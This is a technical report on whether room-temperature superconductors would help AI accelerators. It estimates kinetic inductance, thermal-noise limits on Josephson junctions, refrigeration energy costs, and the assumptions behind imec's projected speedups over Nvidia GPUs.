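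Accelerating the pairs takes energy, and the pairs give it back when they slow down. The circuit therefore behaves as if the wire had more inductance, which physicists call kinetic inductance. For a thin wire with cross-section *A*, it is

*L*ₖ = μ₀λ²/*A*

per unit of length, where μ₀ is the magnetic constant, 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ henries per metre.

With a penetration depth λ of 150 nanometres, the 20-by-40-nanometre wire has a kinetic inductance of 35 picohenries per micrometre, at least 70 times the ordinary inductance that Ho and colleagues give. The penetration depth increases with temperature. A common approximation makes λ² proportional to 1/(1 − (*T*/*T*c)⁴), so at 85 °C a wire made of a material with a critical temperature of 400 K would have 2.8 times as much kinetic inductance, or 98 picohenries per micrometre. A signal would then take 140 picoseconds per millimetre, or 2,800 picoseconds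 across 20 millimetres (own arithmetic), which is hardly faster than the 3,200 picoseconds for a wire with repeaters. The superconducting wire would still take up much less space and need no repeaters, but it could not carry enough current to send such a signal.

Kinetic inductance would affect short wires as well. In the earlier estimate, a 10-micrometre wire starts to ring when the circuit's total resistance falls below about 140 ohms. Kinetic inductance in the thin superconducting wire raises this threshold to about 1,400 ohms (own arithmetic). That is almost exactly the resistance of the transistor in that example, so designers would have to start worrying about false signals from ringing.

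Making the wire thicker solves the problem, but most wires in a processor are much smaller than the size required. At 85 °C, a wire made of this hypothetical material would have to be roughly 400 nanometres wide and high for its kinetic inductance to fall to about the level of its ordinary inductance.

### What engineers worked out between 1987 and 1991

Physicists discovered the copper-oxide superconductors in 1986, and by early 1987 they had one that worked in liquid nitrogen, at 77 K. Ordinary CMOS chips also run at that temperature, so for a few years engineers studied what would happen if the transistors stayed and only the wires became superconducting, which is almost the same problem as the one here.

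Frye, at Bell Labs, compared the new materials with copper in *An analysis of superconducting chip-to-chip interconnections* (1987). The samples then available could carry 10³ A/cm², and at that current density superconducting lines were better only over distances of more than a metre. At 10⁴ A/cm² they would have a significant number of uses, and at 5 × 10⁵ A/cm² they could replace metal throughout a high-performance system. These figures are for links between chips, and the smallest wires on a modern chip would need to carry about 60 times the highest of these current densities. However, Frye noted that lower signal levels would favour superconductors, and supply voltages have since fallen from 5 V to less than 1 V.

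Two studies from 1989 found that the main benefit would be denser wiring. *A comparison of lossy and superconducting interconnect for computers*, by Hilbert, Gibson and Herrell, calculated the delays of ordinary and superconducting lines. Superconductors performed better only for narrow lines with strong drivers, and their main advantage was that a computer would need fewer layers of wiring. *Analysis of the trade-offs between conventional and superconducting interconnections* also found that density would be a greater benefit than bandwidth for most systems with semiconductor chips.

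The density gain could be very large. In *Applicability of Superconducting Interconnection Technology for High Speed ICs and Systems* (1991), written under contract to the US defence research agency DARPA, Quad Design considered a six-inch square module that held 576 chips of 10,000 gates each, packed edge to edge. The chips needed more than 100,000 connections, and the longest wire could have at most 10 ohms of resistance. Copper wires had to be about 50 micrometres wide to meet that limit, so the module needed 62 layers of signal wiring and 93 layers of metal in all. Superconducting wires could be 1.5 to 2 micrometres wide, so the module needed only two signal layers.

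Krusius and Pence (1989), in *Potential of low temperature CMOS with normal and superconductive interconnect*, reported the most striking gain in speed. They simulated a processor with 500,000 circuits on 25 chips in a single module. The best design with superconducting wires at 77 K had a cycle time of 9.6 nanoseconds, about a sixth of the baseline's with ordinary metal wires at 300 K.

Much of that gain came from the cold. *Low Temperature Semiconductors and High Temperature Superconductors* (1989), another Bell Labs study, reports that CMOS circuits become two to three times as fast in liquid nitrogen with no other change. Dividing six by two or three leaves a factor of two to three for the wires (own arithmetic). This split is rough because better transistors also charge wires faster, and because cold copper could provide some of the gain attributed here to superconductivity. Hassan and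 colleagues' measurements show that cooling to 77 K halves the resistance of a chip's lower metal layers and cuts that of the upper ones by up to a factor of five.

Quad Design was more cautious about speed. It estimated that wires took up 25% to 40% of the cycle time, so by Amdahl's law even instantaneous wires would make the computer only 1.33 to 1.67 times as fast. It forecast a gain of up to threefold from combining cold transistors with tight packing. It said the design's appeal had "nothing to do with the interconnects being superconducting per se". Any other technology that allowed the same packing at the same temperature would have worked as well, though cooling the copper would only have halved the number of layers.

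Quad Design was promoting a development programme it had helped to organise, so it was not a neutral judge. It expected annual sales of superconducting modules to pass a billion dollars by about 2000, but no such market appeared. Its calculations are still useful, and the admission about superconductivity is more convincing because it came from an advocate.

### What carries over to today's accelerators

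Colder transistors accounted for perhaps half of the improvement in the simulated processor, and a room-temperature superconductor would not bring that gain. The remaining gain in speed would also be much smaller today. In a multichip processor of 1989, a signal often had to travel from one chip to another within a clock cycle, so shorter wire delays allowed a faster clock. In a modern accelerator, signals that travel long distances have several cycles to arrive, and Nvidia's B200 slows its clock because of power, not wire delay. Ho and colleagues already predicted that chip-length wires would not limit the clock.

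Faster wires would still save three or four cycles each time a signal crossed the chip. This would help a little when a language model writes an answer for one user and the chip has little else to do while it waits. The savings would matter less in a large matrix multiplication, where the chip can usually do other work during the wait.

In CMOS chips, charging a wire takes the same energy whatever its resistance, so superconducting wires would not reduce that energy. *The need for sustainable hardware*, an article from the Belgian chip research centre imec, argues that superconducting wires need little energy to move bits because they have no resistance. This is reasonable for superconducting logic, which uses very small pulses, but not for CMOS.

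A superconducting wire could save the energy used by repeaters, which is 43% of a long wire's total by Pan and Naeemi's formula. Data movement took 17.9% of the energy in Liu and colleagues' matrix multiplication on the B200. Even if all of that energy went to long wires with the largest repeaters, the chip would save less than 8% of its energy (own arithmetic). Using smaller voltage changes is far more effective. Ho did this on a test chip with ordinary wires and cut the energy of 10-millimetre connections about tenfold.

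Thinner wires offer a larger saving. Much of a wire's capacitance is to its neighbours on the same layer, so halving its height reduces the charge it stores. With copper, the higher resistance makes this unattractive. Hassan and colleagues studied thinner copper wires at 77 K, where copper's resistance is low enough to allow them. In their simulation of the 4-millimetre wire, cooling cut the energy by a factor of 10.5, but the drop in supply voltage from 0.8 to 0.25 V accounts for a factor of 10.2 (own arithmetic), so lower resistance alone contributed almost nothing. When they also halved the height of the metal, the energy fell by another 43% at the same voltage.

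They then applied thinner metal to the layout of a small processor core. Total power fell by 11.6%, and by 26% when they used the resulting gain in speed to lower the voltage further. If a superconductor allowed the same changes in a room-temperature accelerator, the chip could do 1.13 to 1.35 times as much work per joule (own arithmetic). The upper end looks optimistic because most of the wiring in that core was on the lower and middle layers, where wires are already small, and thinning them further would lower the current they can carry and raise their kinetic inductance.

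The old argument about density applies better to the wires between chips, which are larger. *CLIPGen* (2026) models links between chips in the same package that carry 48 billion bits a second on each lane, with a reference distance of 30 millimetres. The transmitter and receiver together may take about 333 picoseconds. The signal takes about 200 picoseconds to travel that distance at the speed of light in a typical insulator (own arithmetic). Signals in the wide copper wires of an ordinary package already travel at close to that speed, so a superconductor would hardly reduce the delay.

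Superconducting wire could help more on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring that connects an accelerator to its stacked memory. In *CLIPGen*, the contacts on an interposer are 25 micrometres apart, against 113 micrometres on an ordinary package, which allows about 20 times as many per unit of area. Copper wires that fine have high resistance. With a superconductor, designers could run more wires side by side or place memory farther from the processor, and either could increase the chip's memory bandwidth. Designers would also need room for more contacts, and the memory cells would still use as much energy per bit.

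Engineers have already built superconducting links of this length for superconducting logic. In *Design and testing of high-speed interconnects for Superconducting multi-chip modules* (2012), every tested link between chips worked at 60 GHz or more, over lines of 1.8 to 20 millimetres. The modules survived more than 100 cycles of cooling and warming. These links worked at very low temperatures with much smaller signals than CMOS uses, so they are better evidence about the wires than about how an accelerator would drive them.

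Cables between boards and racks have the least strict material requirements. They are cooler than the chips and thick enough to tolerate a low critical current density, and Frye found an advantage beyond a metre even at 10³ A/cm². Copper's resistance also rises at high frequencies, because the current concentrates in a thin layer at the surface. Quad Design's figures show its surface resistance tripling between 1 and 10 GHz. A superconducting cable could therefore carry fast signals farther than copper before they needed amplification. It would have to compete with optical fibre, which already does this over much longer distances but needs extra components to convert electrical signals to light and back.

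## Why superconducting logic loses much of its advantage at room temperature

Superconducting wires do little for a CMOS chip because each transistor still has to charge its wires to most of a volt. Superconducting logic avoids this by replacing the transistors with Josephson junctions, which signal with pulses of less than a millivolt. Today's superconducting circuits can use such small signals because they sit in liquid helium at 4.2 K, where there is little thermal noise. At 300 K the thermal energy is 71 times as large, and the signals have to grow with it.

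### How a junction switches and carries a bit

In a Josephson junction, the barrier between the two superconductors is usually an insulator thin enough for electron pairs to tunnel through. The pairs in each superconductor share a single quantum wave. The current across the barrier is *I*c sin φ, where φ is the difference in phase between the two waves and *I*c is the junction's critical current. A steady current below *I*c crosses without any voltage. When the phase difference changes, a voltage appears in proportion to the rate of change:

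*V* = (Φ₀/2π) dφ/d*t*

Φ₀ is the magnetic flux quantum, 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers. When φ makes a full turn of 2π, the junction produces a voltage pulse whose area (voltage multiplied by time) is exactly Φ₀, or about 2 millivolt-picoseconds. A 3-picosecond pulse is therefore about 0.7 millivolts high.

In most designs a constant bias current *I*b, typically 70% of *I*c, flows through each junction. The junction then behaves like a ball on a tilted sheet of corrugated iron, with the energy

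*E*(φ) = *E*J (1 − cos φ − φ*I*b/*I*c), where *E*J = *I*cΦ₀/2π

The bias current provides the tilt. Normally the ball rests in a trough. An incoming pulse briefly pushes the total current above *I*c, so the trough disappears and the ball rolls down to the next one. A resistor across the junction damps the motion so that the ball stops there. The junction has switched once and emitted its own pulse, which pushes the next biased junction above its critical current. *Characterization of a fabrication process for the integration of superconducting qubits* describes pulses travelling through a circuit in this way.

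A flux quantum can travel as a voltage pulse or stay in one place as a current circulating in a superconducting loop, as *Ultra-Low-Power Superconductor Logic* (Herr, Herr and colleagues, 2011) explains. A loop of inductance *L* that holds one quantum carries a current of about Φ₀/*L*, which represents a 1, and an empty loop represents a 0. To read the bit, the circuit sends in a clock pulse. If the loop current is present, it adds to the clock current and the output junction switches. Otherwise there is no output pulse. An AND gate emits a pulse when clocked only if pulses have arrived at both inputs.

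Each time a junction switches, it turns *I*bΦ₀ of energy into heat in the damping resistor, and engineers often use the slightly larger *I*cΦ₀ as an estimate. For a typical small junction with a critical current of 100 microamperes (µA), that is 0.21 attojoules (aJ, or 10⁻¹⁸ joules). A transistor that charges the 10-micrometre wire from the earlier examples (2 femtofarads) to 0.8 V dissipates 640 aJ. A logic operation on one bit takes about ten junction switches by Tolpygo's count, or about 2.1 aJ, which is still about 300 times less than the transistor dissipates.

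### How thermal noise sets the size of a junction

Random thermal motion occasionally kicks the ball over the ridge when no pulse has arrived, and the circuit then reads a 0 as a 1. Ucpinar, Razmkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Demonstration of a Superconductor SFQ-Based ADC for High-Frequency Signal Acquisition*, estimate the chance as

*P* ≈ exp(−*E*J/*kT*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. The table applies this formula at two temperatures (own arithmetic).

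| Temperature | Critical current | *E*J/*kT* | Chance of an error per attempt | Energy per switch, *I*cΦ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 K | 100 µA | 570 | about 10⁻²⁴⁷ | 0.21 aJ |
| 300 K | 100 µA | 8 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 0.21 aJ |
| 300 K | 0.58 mA | 46 | about 10⁻²⁰ | 1.2 aJ |
| 300 K | 7.1 mA | 570 | about 10⁻²⁴⁷ | 15 aJ |

An "attempt" is one small oscillation of the ball in its trough. Junctions of this kind oscillate about 250 billion times a second, so at 300 K the 100 µA junction would switch by mistake about 90 million times a second (own arithmetic), which is too often for any computer to work.

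A larger critical current, *I*c, reduces thermal errors by raising the energy barriers between a junction's states. To keep the same protection, *I*c has to grow in proportion to temperature, and the energy per switch grows with it. *Thermal budget of superconducting digital circuits at sub-kelvin temperatures*, by Savin, Pekola and colleagues, gives the same rule for circuits colder than liquid helium, where engineers want smaller junctions.

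The rule doesn't depend on the exact error formula. Herr and colleagues noted in 2011 that the noise current in a circuit grows as the square root of *I*c, while the disturbance needed to cause an error grows in proportion to *I*c. The noise also grows as the square root of temperature, so the safety margin depends only on *I*c/*T*.

In *High resolution superconducting single flux quantum comparator for sub kelvin temperatures*, Savin, Pekola and colleagues tested the noise part of this argument on comparators, circuits that decide which way a current flows. The range of currents over which a comparator gave uncertain answers scaled as √(*T* × *I*c), except at the lowest temperatures, where overheated resistors or quantum noise stopped it from shrinking further. Nobody has been able to check this rule in a working circuit at 300 K, but thermal noise is well understood and there is no obvious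 reason for the rule to fail.

### Why the bare minimum is too small

Even with an error chance of 10⁻²⁰, a chip with a billion junctions that each had ten billion chances to fail every second would make an error about every ten seconds (own arithmetic). *Measurement and Data-Assisted Simulation of Bit Error Rate in RQL Circuits* (Herr, Braun and colleagues, 2021) puts the acceptable rate for large systems at about 10⁻²⁴ per gate, which would mean roughly one error a day on the same chip.

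The bias current makes matters worse because it tilts the sheet and lowers the ridge in front of the ball. For a single junction, the height of the ridge is approximately

Δ*U* ≈ (2/3) *E*J (2 − 2*I*b/*I*c)^(3/2)

The energy barrier is 0.31 *E*J at a bias of 70% and only 0.06 *E*J at 90%. A junction with a critical current of 0.58 mA and a 70% bias would therefore have an exponent of 14 instead of 46, and an error chance of about 6 in 10 million. Restoring the exponent to 46 would take a critical current of 1.9 mA and 3.9 aJ per switch (own arithmetic). Designers could use less bias, but the junctions would then switch more slowly and need a stronger input.

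Manufacturing variation also uses up some of the margin. According to Tolpygo, a typical cell tolerates a change of about 30% in any single junction when everything else is on target, but complete circuits often tolerate a change of less than 10% in their bias current. Larger junctions help somewhat because they vary less from one to the next.

However, junctions in a real circuit resist noise better than they would alone. Herr and colleagues measured logic gates at 3.4 GHz in 2021 and found that a false pulse has to form across about three neighbouring junctions at once. The gates therefore resisted noise as if each junction had about three times its actual critical current. The team extrapolated an error rate of 10⁻¹¹⁰ for an AND gate from measurements near failure. *Thermal noise induced switching of Josephson logic devices* (Klein and Mukherjee, IBM, 1982) similarly found that a three-junction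 device has the same rate of noise switching as a single junction with the same total critical current.

Circuits that store a bit until the clock signal arrives are less protected against errors, because one or two isolated junctions determine the result. For a storage gate with 50 µA junctions, Herr and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁵, and wrote that the gate would need larger junctions to allow for manufacturing variation. Scaled to 300 K, 50 µA becomes 3.6 mA, with 7.4 aJ per switch (own arithmetic). This looks like a better guide than either extreme in the table, because 0.58 mA leaves no margin and 7.1 mA preserves more margin than current circuits need.

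At 85 °C, the chip temperature assumed earlier, all the room-temperature currents and energies would be another 19% higher.

### Warming the circuit costs as much as ideal refrigeration

The larger junctions needed at room temperature would cancel most of the energy saved by removing the refrigerator. If the refrigerator being replaced were ideal, they would cancel all of it.

A refrigerator uses work to move heat from a cold chip to a warm room. Thermodynamics sets the minimum at (*T*hot − *T*cold)/*T*cold joules of work for each joule of heat, or 70.4 joules between 4.2 K and 300 K. Adding the joule the chip itself used brings the total to *T*hot/*T*cold, or 71.4 joules. Running the circuit at room temperature instead raises its switching energy by the same ratio. A switch that dissipates 0.21 aJ at 4.2 K therefore uses 15 aJ of electricity whether it is cooled by an ideal refrigerator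 or run at 300 K.

Room-temperature operation therefore saves only the energy that real refrigerators waste, though they waste a lot. Tolpygo estimates that the largest helium plants, which draw about 400 kW, run at 20% of ideal efficiency, so they use 352 watts to remove one watt of heat. Small coolers reach only 2% and use 3,520 watts. In 2011, Herr and colleagues assumed 1,000 watts per watt of heat removed.

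| Refrigerator, watts used per watt removed | Electricity saved by running at 300 K instead |
|---|---|
| 70.4 (ideal) | none |
| 352 (large helium plant) | 5-fold |
| 1,000 | 14-fold |
| 3,520 (small cooler) | 49-fold |

The savings are this report's own calculations and assume the same error margin at both temperatures. A large data centre would use the most efficient kind of refrigeration plant, so eliminating it would save about a factor of five, plus whatever is saved by avoiding heat leaks through the cables. That is valuable, but far less than the factor of several hundred that might be expected from removing the refrigerator.

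Tolpygo makes this argument more generally. At any temperature, a switch's energy must be far enough above thermal noise for the switch to be reliable. He concludes that, of two computers with similar designs and the same ratio of switching energy to *kT*, the cold one can use less energy only if its refrigerator is almost ideal. His formula leaves out the electricity the cold chip itself uses. Once that is included, the cold computer can at best match the other's energy use (own arithmetic).

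### How it would compare with CMOS

If a multiply-add unit has 8,000 junctions and each switches once per operation, the unit would dissipate about 118 femtojoules (fJ, or thousandths of a picojoule) at 7.1 mA and about 10 fJ at 0.58 mA. An H100 uses about 1,040 fJ for a 16-bit multiply-add. On this comparison, superconducting logic would still be 9 to 100 times as efficient at room temperature.

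Two other comparisons are much less favourable. Tolpygo imagined a superconducting copy of an Intel i7-4790, a desktop processor that draws 88 W, with one junction for each of its 1.4 billion transistors and the same 4 GHz clock. The junctions would dissipate 0.71 W at 4.2 K, and refrigeration would raise the total to between 250 and 2,500 W. At room temperature, the junctions would need no refrigeration but would dissipate 71 times as much, or 51 W.

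The other comparison uses an adder for two 4-bit numbers. *SFQ-Based CJoin Gate Implementation for Ultra-Low-Power Brownian Logic Circuits* (Takagi, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) gives 21.8 fJ for an ordinary superconducting version at 4.2 K, before refrigeration, and 2.5 fJ for a 16-nanometre CMOS version. It reports that about 95% of the power in such superconducting circuits goes to supplying the bias current. Eliminating all of that would leave about 1.1 fJ, or 78 fJ at 300 K when scaled in proportion to temperature.

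| Circuit | Superconducting at 300 K, same margin as at 4.2 K | Superconducting at 300 K, bare minimum | CMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add unit, 8,000 switches | 118 fJ | 10 fJ | 1,040 fJ |
| Processor, 1.4 billion devices at 4 GHz | 51 W | 4 W | 88 W |
| 4-bit adder | 78 fJ | 6 fJ | 2.5 fJ |

The room-temperature figures are own arithmetic.

The multiply-add comparison probably overstates the advantage of superconductors. The H100 figure comes from measurements on a working chip and probably includes some clocking and local data movement, whereas the 118 fJ figure includes only the energy used to switch the junctions. Herr and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that in the oldest kind of flux-quantum logic, the resistors that supply the bias current dissipate ten times as much energy as the junctions. With such resistors, the multiply-add would use about 1,300 fJ and the advantage would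 disappear. Newer designs replace the resistors with inductors or supply the bias as alternating current.

The adder comparison may be too harsh on superconducting logic, since one small circuit is weak evidence about a whole accelerator. The processor comparison uses a 22-nanometre chip that is far less efficient than current ones, which makes superconducting logic look better. But it also rests on the assumption that superconducting designs should copy CMOS, which Tolpygo himself thinks is a mistake.

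Herr and colleagues, who developed their logic at Northrop Grumman, were more optimistic in 2011. They claimed that it would use 300 times less electricity than projected CMOS, even with refrigeration. They also wrote that the circuits did nearly 1,000 times as many operations per joule as high-performance CMOS and that the refrigerator would need 1,000 watts for each watt of heat it removed. Those two figures would leave no advantage, so the basis for the factor of 300 is unclear. If the gain on the chip is 1,000-fold, warming the chip to 300 K would reduce it to 14-fold (own arithmetic), close to the result for the multiply-add unit.

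A gain of a few times seems more likely than one of a hundred, and none of these estimates can rule out a loss.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K and 71 times less at 4.2 K. Ray and Crutchfield (2022), in *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing*, estimate that transistor logic operates at 1,000 to 10,000 times this limit and could never work accurately below about 100 times. A junction that dissipates 15 aJ at room temperature is at about 5,000 times the limit (own arithmetic), within the range they give for transistors, so simply as a switch it would have no clear advantage over them.

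Superconducting logic's advantage would be in the wiring. A flux-quantum pulse passes along a superconducting wire at a few millivolts at most, so the energy to charge the wire is negligible. Ten superconducting switches at 15 aJ each dissipate 150 aJ, less than a quarter of the 640 aJ that a transistor dissipates when it charges a 10-micrometre wire. With a one-micrometre wire, the transistor would dissipate only 64 aJ on the wire and could easily use less energy overall (own arithmetic).

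### Thousands of amperes and very small inductors

Larger critical currents also make the circuits harder to build. In the common designs, all the junctions draw their bias current in parallel from one supply. If each junction has a critical current of 7.1 mA and is biased at 70% of that, a million junctions would need about 5,000 A (own arithmetic). An AI chip draws over 1,000 A, but that current supplies tens of billions of transistors.

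The problem exists even in liquid helium. Tolpygo calculates that typical present circuits need 122 A per million junctions, but when he wrote, the most anyone had delivered to a working circuit of this kind was about 3 A. The current's magnetic fields can leave stray flux in the loops and disrupt the logic. This limited the largest parallel-biased circuits to around 12,000 junctions for about ten years.

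Engineers can pass the same current through many blocks in series, though this takes extra circuitry at every boundary. Alternating current is a better solution. Herr and colleagues calculated that one power line carrying 15 mA could supply a million junctions at 6 GHz, because the line couples magnetically to the junctions and effectively powers them in series. If that design scaled perfectly to room temperature, its power would grow by a factor of 71 and its current by the square root of 71, to about 130 mA (own arithmetic). The supply current therefore rules out only some kinds of superconducting logic at room temperature.

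The inductors are harder to avoid. One flux quantum drives a current of Φ₀/*L* around a loop of inductance *L*. If *L* is too large, this current is too small to help switch a junction, and if *L* is too small, the loop can't hold the quantum. The product of the critical current *I*c and *L* therefore has to stay near a fixed value. Ucpinar and colleagues use the rule that *I*c*L* should exceed Φ₀ for a loop to store a bit. Tolpygo finds that *I*c*L* is about a third of Φ₀ for the average loop in published circuits. At that value, the inductance is 6.6 picohenries (pH) for a critical current of 100 µA but only 0.09 pH for 7.1 mA.

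At Tolpygo's figure of 0.6 pH per micrometre for a narrow line, the inductor shrinks from 11 to 0.15 micrometres long, while the junction grows. At his process's current density of 100 µA per square micrometre, a 7.1 mA junction would be about 9.5 micrometres across (own arithmetic), so the inductor would be far too short to reach from one junction to the next.

A wider wire has less inductance per micrometre, but a square piece of wire of any size has an inductance of at least μ₀*d*, where *d* is the distance to the metal layer that carries the return current. In Tolpygo's process *d* is 200 nanometres, which gives 0.25 pH. A 0.09 pH inductor would therefore have to be almost three times as wide as it was long, even without the kinetic inductance that thin superconductors add. At 0.58 mA the loop could have an inductance of 1.1 pH, which is much easier to make, so designers would have a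 strong reason to accept the smallest error margin they could.

### Ways to keep more of the advantage

A superconductor with a high critical temperature would improve the junctions in one way, by raising the product of their critical current and resistance. This product rises with the energy gap, the energy needed to break up an electron pair, which is normally larger in such a material. By the standard formula for conventional superconductors, the product for a material with a critical temperature of 400 K would be about 25 times as large at 300 K as it is for niobium, the usual material, at 4.2 K. With an identical barrier, the junction could carry about 25 times as much current per unit of area, so a 7.1 mA junction would be about 1.9 micrometres across instead of 9.5 (own arithmetic). At 85 °C, closer to the critical temperature, roughly half of this gain would be left.

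The junctions would also switch faster. With the right damping, a pulse's height grows as the square root of the current density, and a taller pulse takes less time because its area is fixed. A current density 25 times as high would make switching about five times as fast. The energy per switch would stay the same because *I*bΦ₀ doesn't depend on speed. Tolpygo expects clock rates of about 70 GHz from the present process, so several hundred gigahertz might be possible. Cooling would also be easier, because liquid helium removes only about 1 W per square centimetre without warming the chip much, while ordinary processors already give off 100 times that.

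Such a chip could be excellent for a task that has to run one step after another, but it would be less useful as an AI accelerator. Tolpygo estimates that its junctions would be packed about a thousand times less densely than modern transistors, and a clock a few hundred times as fast as an accelerator's would not quite make up for that.

Operators could also cool the new material to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The same error margin would then need 1.8 mA and 3.8 aJ per switch, and the loops could have four times as much inductance as at 300 K. With an ideal refrigerator, the electricity per switch would again be 15 aJ. With one that reached 20% of the ideal efficiency, it would be about 59 aJ (own arithmetic). Cooling would thus make the circuits easier to build but increase the electricity used for switching.

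The thermal argument is weaker for circuits that don't let the ball roll freely from one trough to the next. In adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP) logic, a bit is stored as which of two neighbouring valleys the ball is in. An alternating current slowly merges the valleys and separates them again, while a small input current steers the ball to the correct side. The ball stays near the bottom throughout, so it loses little energy. Tolpygo cites a measured loss of about 0.1 *I*cΦ₀ per bit at 5 GHz and regards AQFP as the only superconducting logic of its time that could be truly energy efficient. He also cites an estimate that it could beat CMOS by seven orders of magnitude on some algorithms, even with refrigeration included.

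At room temperature and 7.1 mA, a loss of 0.1 *I*cΦ₀ is 1.5 aJ. This loss still grows with temperature, but from a value ten times lower. Faster junctions should reduce it further, because it depends on how slowly the valleys change relative to the junction's speed. The drawbacks are large cells, since every gate needs transformers, and a clock limited to about 7 GHz in today's circuits. An accelerator that runs at little more than 1 GHz could accept the clock limit more easily than the large cells.

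Ray and Crutchfield propose circuits that could operate below Landauer's limit. The limit applies only when a computer erases information, and their device instead swaps the two values of a bit. It briefly merges the valleys, lets the ball swing to the other side, and separates them again, so most of the energy returns to the control circuit. In their simulations, a swap takes a few nanoseconds and dissipates less than *kT* ln 2. But the ball has to swing with almost no friction, and they simulated temperatures around 1 K. A superconductor close to its critical temperature contains many unpaired electrons, which add friction, so this approach seems poorly suited to a warm chip.

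Another possibility is to use the noise. Takagi and colleagues simulated an adder in which flux quanta move at random through the circuit. Their gate lets two quanta through only when both have arrived, and one-way elements trap them at the outputs once they reach the answer. The junctions have a critical current of 2.15 µA, about twice the typical noise current, and need no bias. The 4-bit adder uses 6.89 aJ at 4.2 K, less than a three-thousandth of the energy of the ordinary superconducting version.

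That figure leaves out refrigeration. With the most efficient plant in Tolpygo's range, the adder would use about 2,400 aJ, almost the same as the 2,495 aJ of the CMOS version. At room temperature it would use about 490 aJ, a fifth of the CMOS figure. Its junctions would need about 150 µA and its main loops about 5 pH (own arithmetic), close to what superconducting foundries already produce. A room-temperature superconductor would therefore suit this kind of logic much better than it would suit ordinary superconducting logic.

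However, nobody has built the adder, and the energy estimate assumes that only the random motion of the quanta uses power. The adder is also slow, taking 2,167 ps on average for an addition, against 938 ps in CMOS and 83 ps in ordinary superconducting logic. Because the quanta move at random, some additions take much longer than the average. Takagi and colleagues have not yet put an upper bound on that time, and a designer would need one before connecting thousands of these adders.

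## What superconducting computers are projected to do for AI

The energy used by a single gate is a poor guide to how fast a whole computer would train or run an AI model. Nobody has built a superconducting computer large enough to measure this, at any temperature, so the best evidence comes from designs for machines cooled with liquid helium. The most detailed design is from imec. In *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) used a model to compare 64 superconducting processors with 64 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. They projected that the superconducting machine would train language models about four times as fast and run them about ten times as fast.

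### The machine imec modelled

Each processor is a stack of chips at 4 K. One chip of 144 square millimetres does the arithmetic, and others hold memory and control circuits. The clock runs at 30 GHz, compared with 2 GHz for the 5-nanometre CMOS in the same study. A multiply-add unit for bf16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, needs about 8,000 Josephson junctions. With over 400,000 of these units busy 80% of the time, the chip does 2.45 PFLOP/s (2.45 × 10¹⁵ operations a second). The study's figure for an H100 is 0.99 PFLOP/s.

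The processors sit in an eight-by-eight grid on a slab of silicon and exchange data over superconducting wires. Their main memory is 2 terabytes of DRAM, the memory chips found in most computers, compared with 5.1 terabytes for 64 H100s. The DRAM is kept at 77 K, and copper lines on a glass bridge connect it to the colder processors.

The superconducting machine trained three GPT models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast. Its arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast, and Kundu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to faster data movement. In inference (running a trained model), it was 9 to 11 times as fast on three models with 70 to 405 billion parameters.

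In these comparisons, each superconducting processor had a memory bandwidth of 16 terabytes a second (TB/s), 4.8 times that of an H100. This ratio is too small to explain a tenfold gain, so the remaining factor of about two must come from faster communication between processors and shorter delays (own arithmetic).

### What the projection depends on

The results come from an analytical model that splits a job into steps and calculates whether arithmetic or data movement takes longer in each. The team had checked the method against real GPUs, which is a good reason to trust it but doesn't validate the superconducting hardware figures used as inputs.

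The most important of those figures is the memory bandwidth. In the baseline design, the link to the DRAM carries 30 TB/s for the whole machine, or 0.47 TB/s per processor, which is a seventh of an H100's bandwidth. The comparison with GPUs uses 16 TB/s per processor, 34 times as much. Kundu and colleagues write that bandwidth can grow with the number of processors, but they specify only the 30 TB/s link.

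One of the paper's own tests suggests what would happen without the increase in bandwidth. The largest model, Llama-405B, read 200 tokens and wrote 200 for eight requests at once, which took 8.8 seconds at 0.5 TB/s per processor and 0.52 seconds at 32 TB/s. If part of that time is fixed and the rest is inversely proportional to bandwidth, the same work would take about 0.65 seconds at 16 TB/s and 9.3 seconds at the baseline 0.47 TB/s. A 9- to 11-fold advantage at 16 TB/s means the H100s would need roughly 6 to 7 seconds, so the superconducting machine would be slower than the GPUs with its baseline link (this report's arithmetic). Its advantage in inference therefore seems to depend entirely on a link that nobody has designed, although an estimate fitted to two points is rough.

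Even 0.47 TB/s may be too high. The specification lists 20,000 wires to the processors at one gigabit a second each, for a total of 2.5 TB/s, but the text gives 20 TB/s. Kundu and colleagues may have confused bits with bytes or meant the wires to run eight times as fast.

The arithmetic chip has a similar problem. At 8,000 junctions each, 400,000 units need 3.2 billion junctions, but at the study's own density the chip holds only 0.58 billion, enough for 72,000 units. The shortfall might not matter, because 2.45 PFLOP/s from 400,000 units means each unit finishes a multiply-add only about every eight clock cycles. If 72,000 units each finished one every cycle, they would reach 3.5 PFLOP/s. At the slower rate, they would reach 0.44 PFLOP/s, less than half the speed of an H100 (own arithmetic).

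### How much survives against newer GPUs

The H100 dates from 2022. Nvidia rates its successor, the B200, at about 2.25 PFLOP/s in the same number format, with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

| Processor | 16-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, as compared with GPUs | 2.45 PFLOP/s | 16 TB/s | 153 |
| Superconducting, baseline design | 2.45 PFLOP/s | 0.47 TB/s | 5,200 |
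| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 PFLOP/s | 3.35 TB/s | 295 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.25 PFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | 281 |

The last column is own arithmetic and, as before, roughly the number of users a processor must serve at once to become compute-bound.

The B200 has 2.3 times the arithmetic speed of the H100 and 2.4 times the bandwidth. Dividing imec's results by these ratios makes the superconducting machine 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as B200s in training and 3.8 to 4.6 times as fast in inference, under imec's assumption of 16 TB/s for each superconducting processor. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is rated at about 22 TB/s, which would reduce the advantage in inference to between 1.4 and 1.7 times (own arithmetic).

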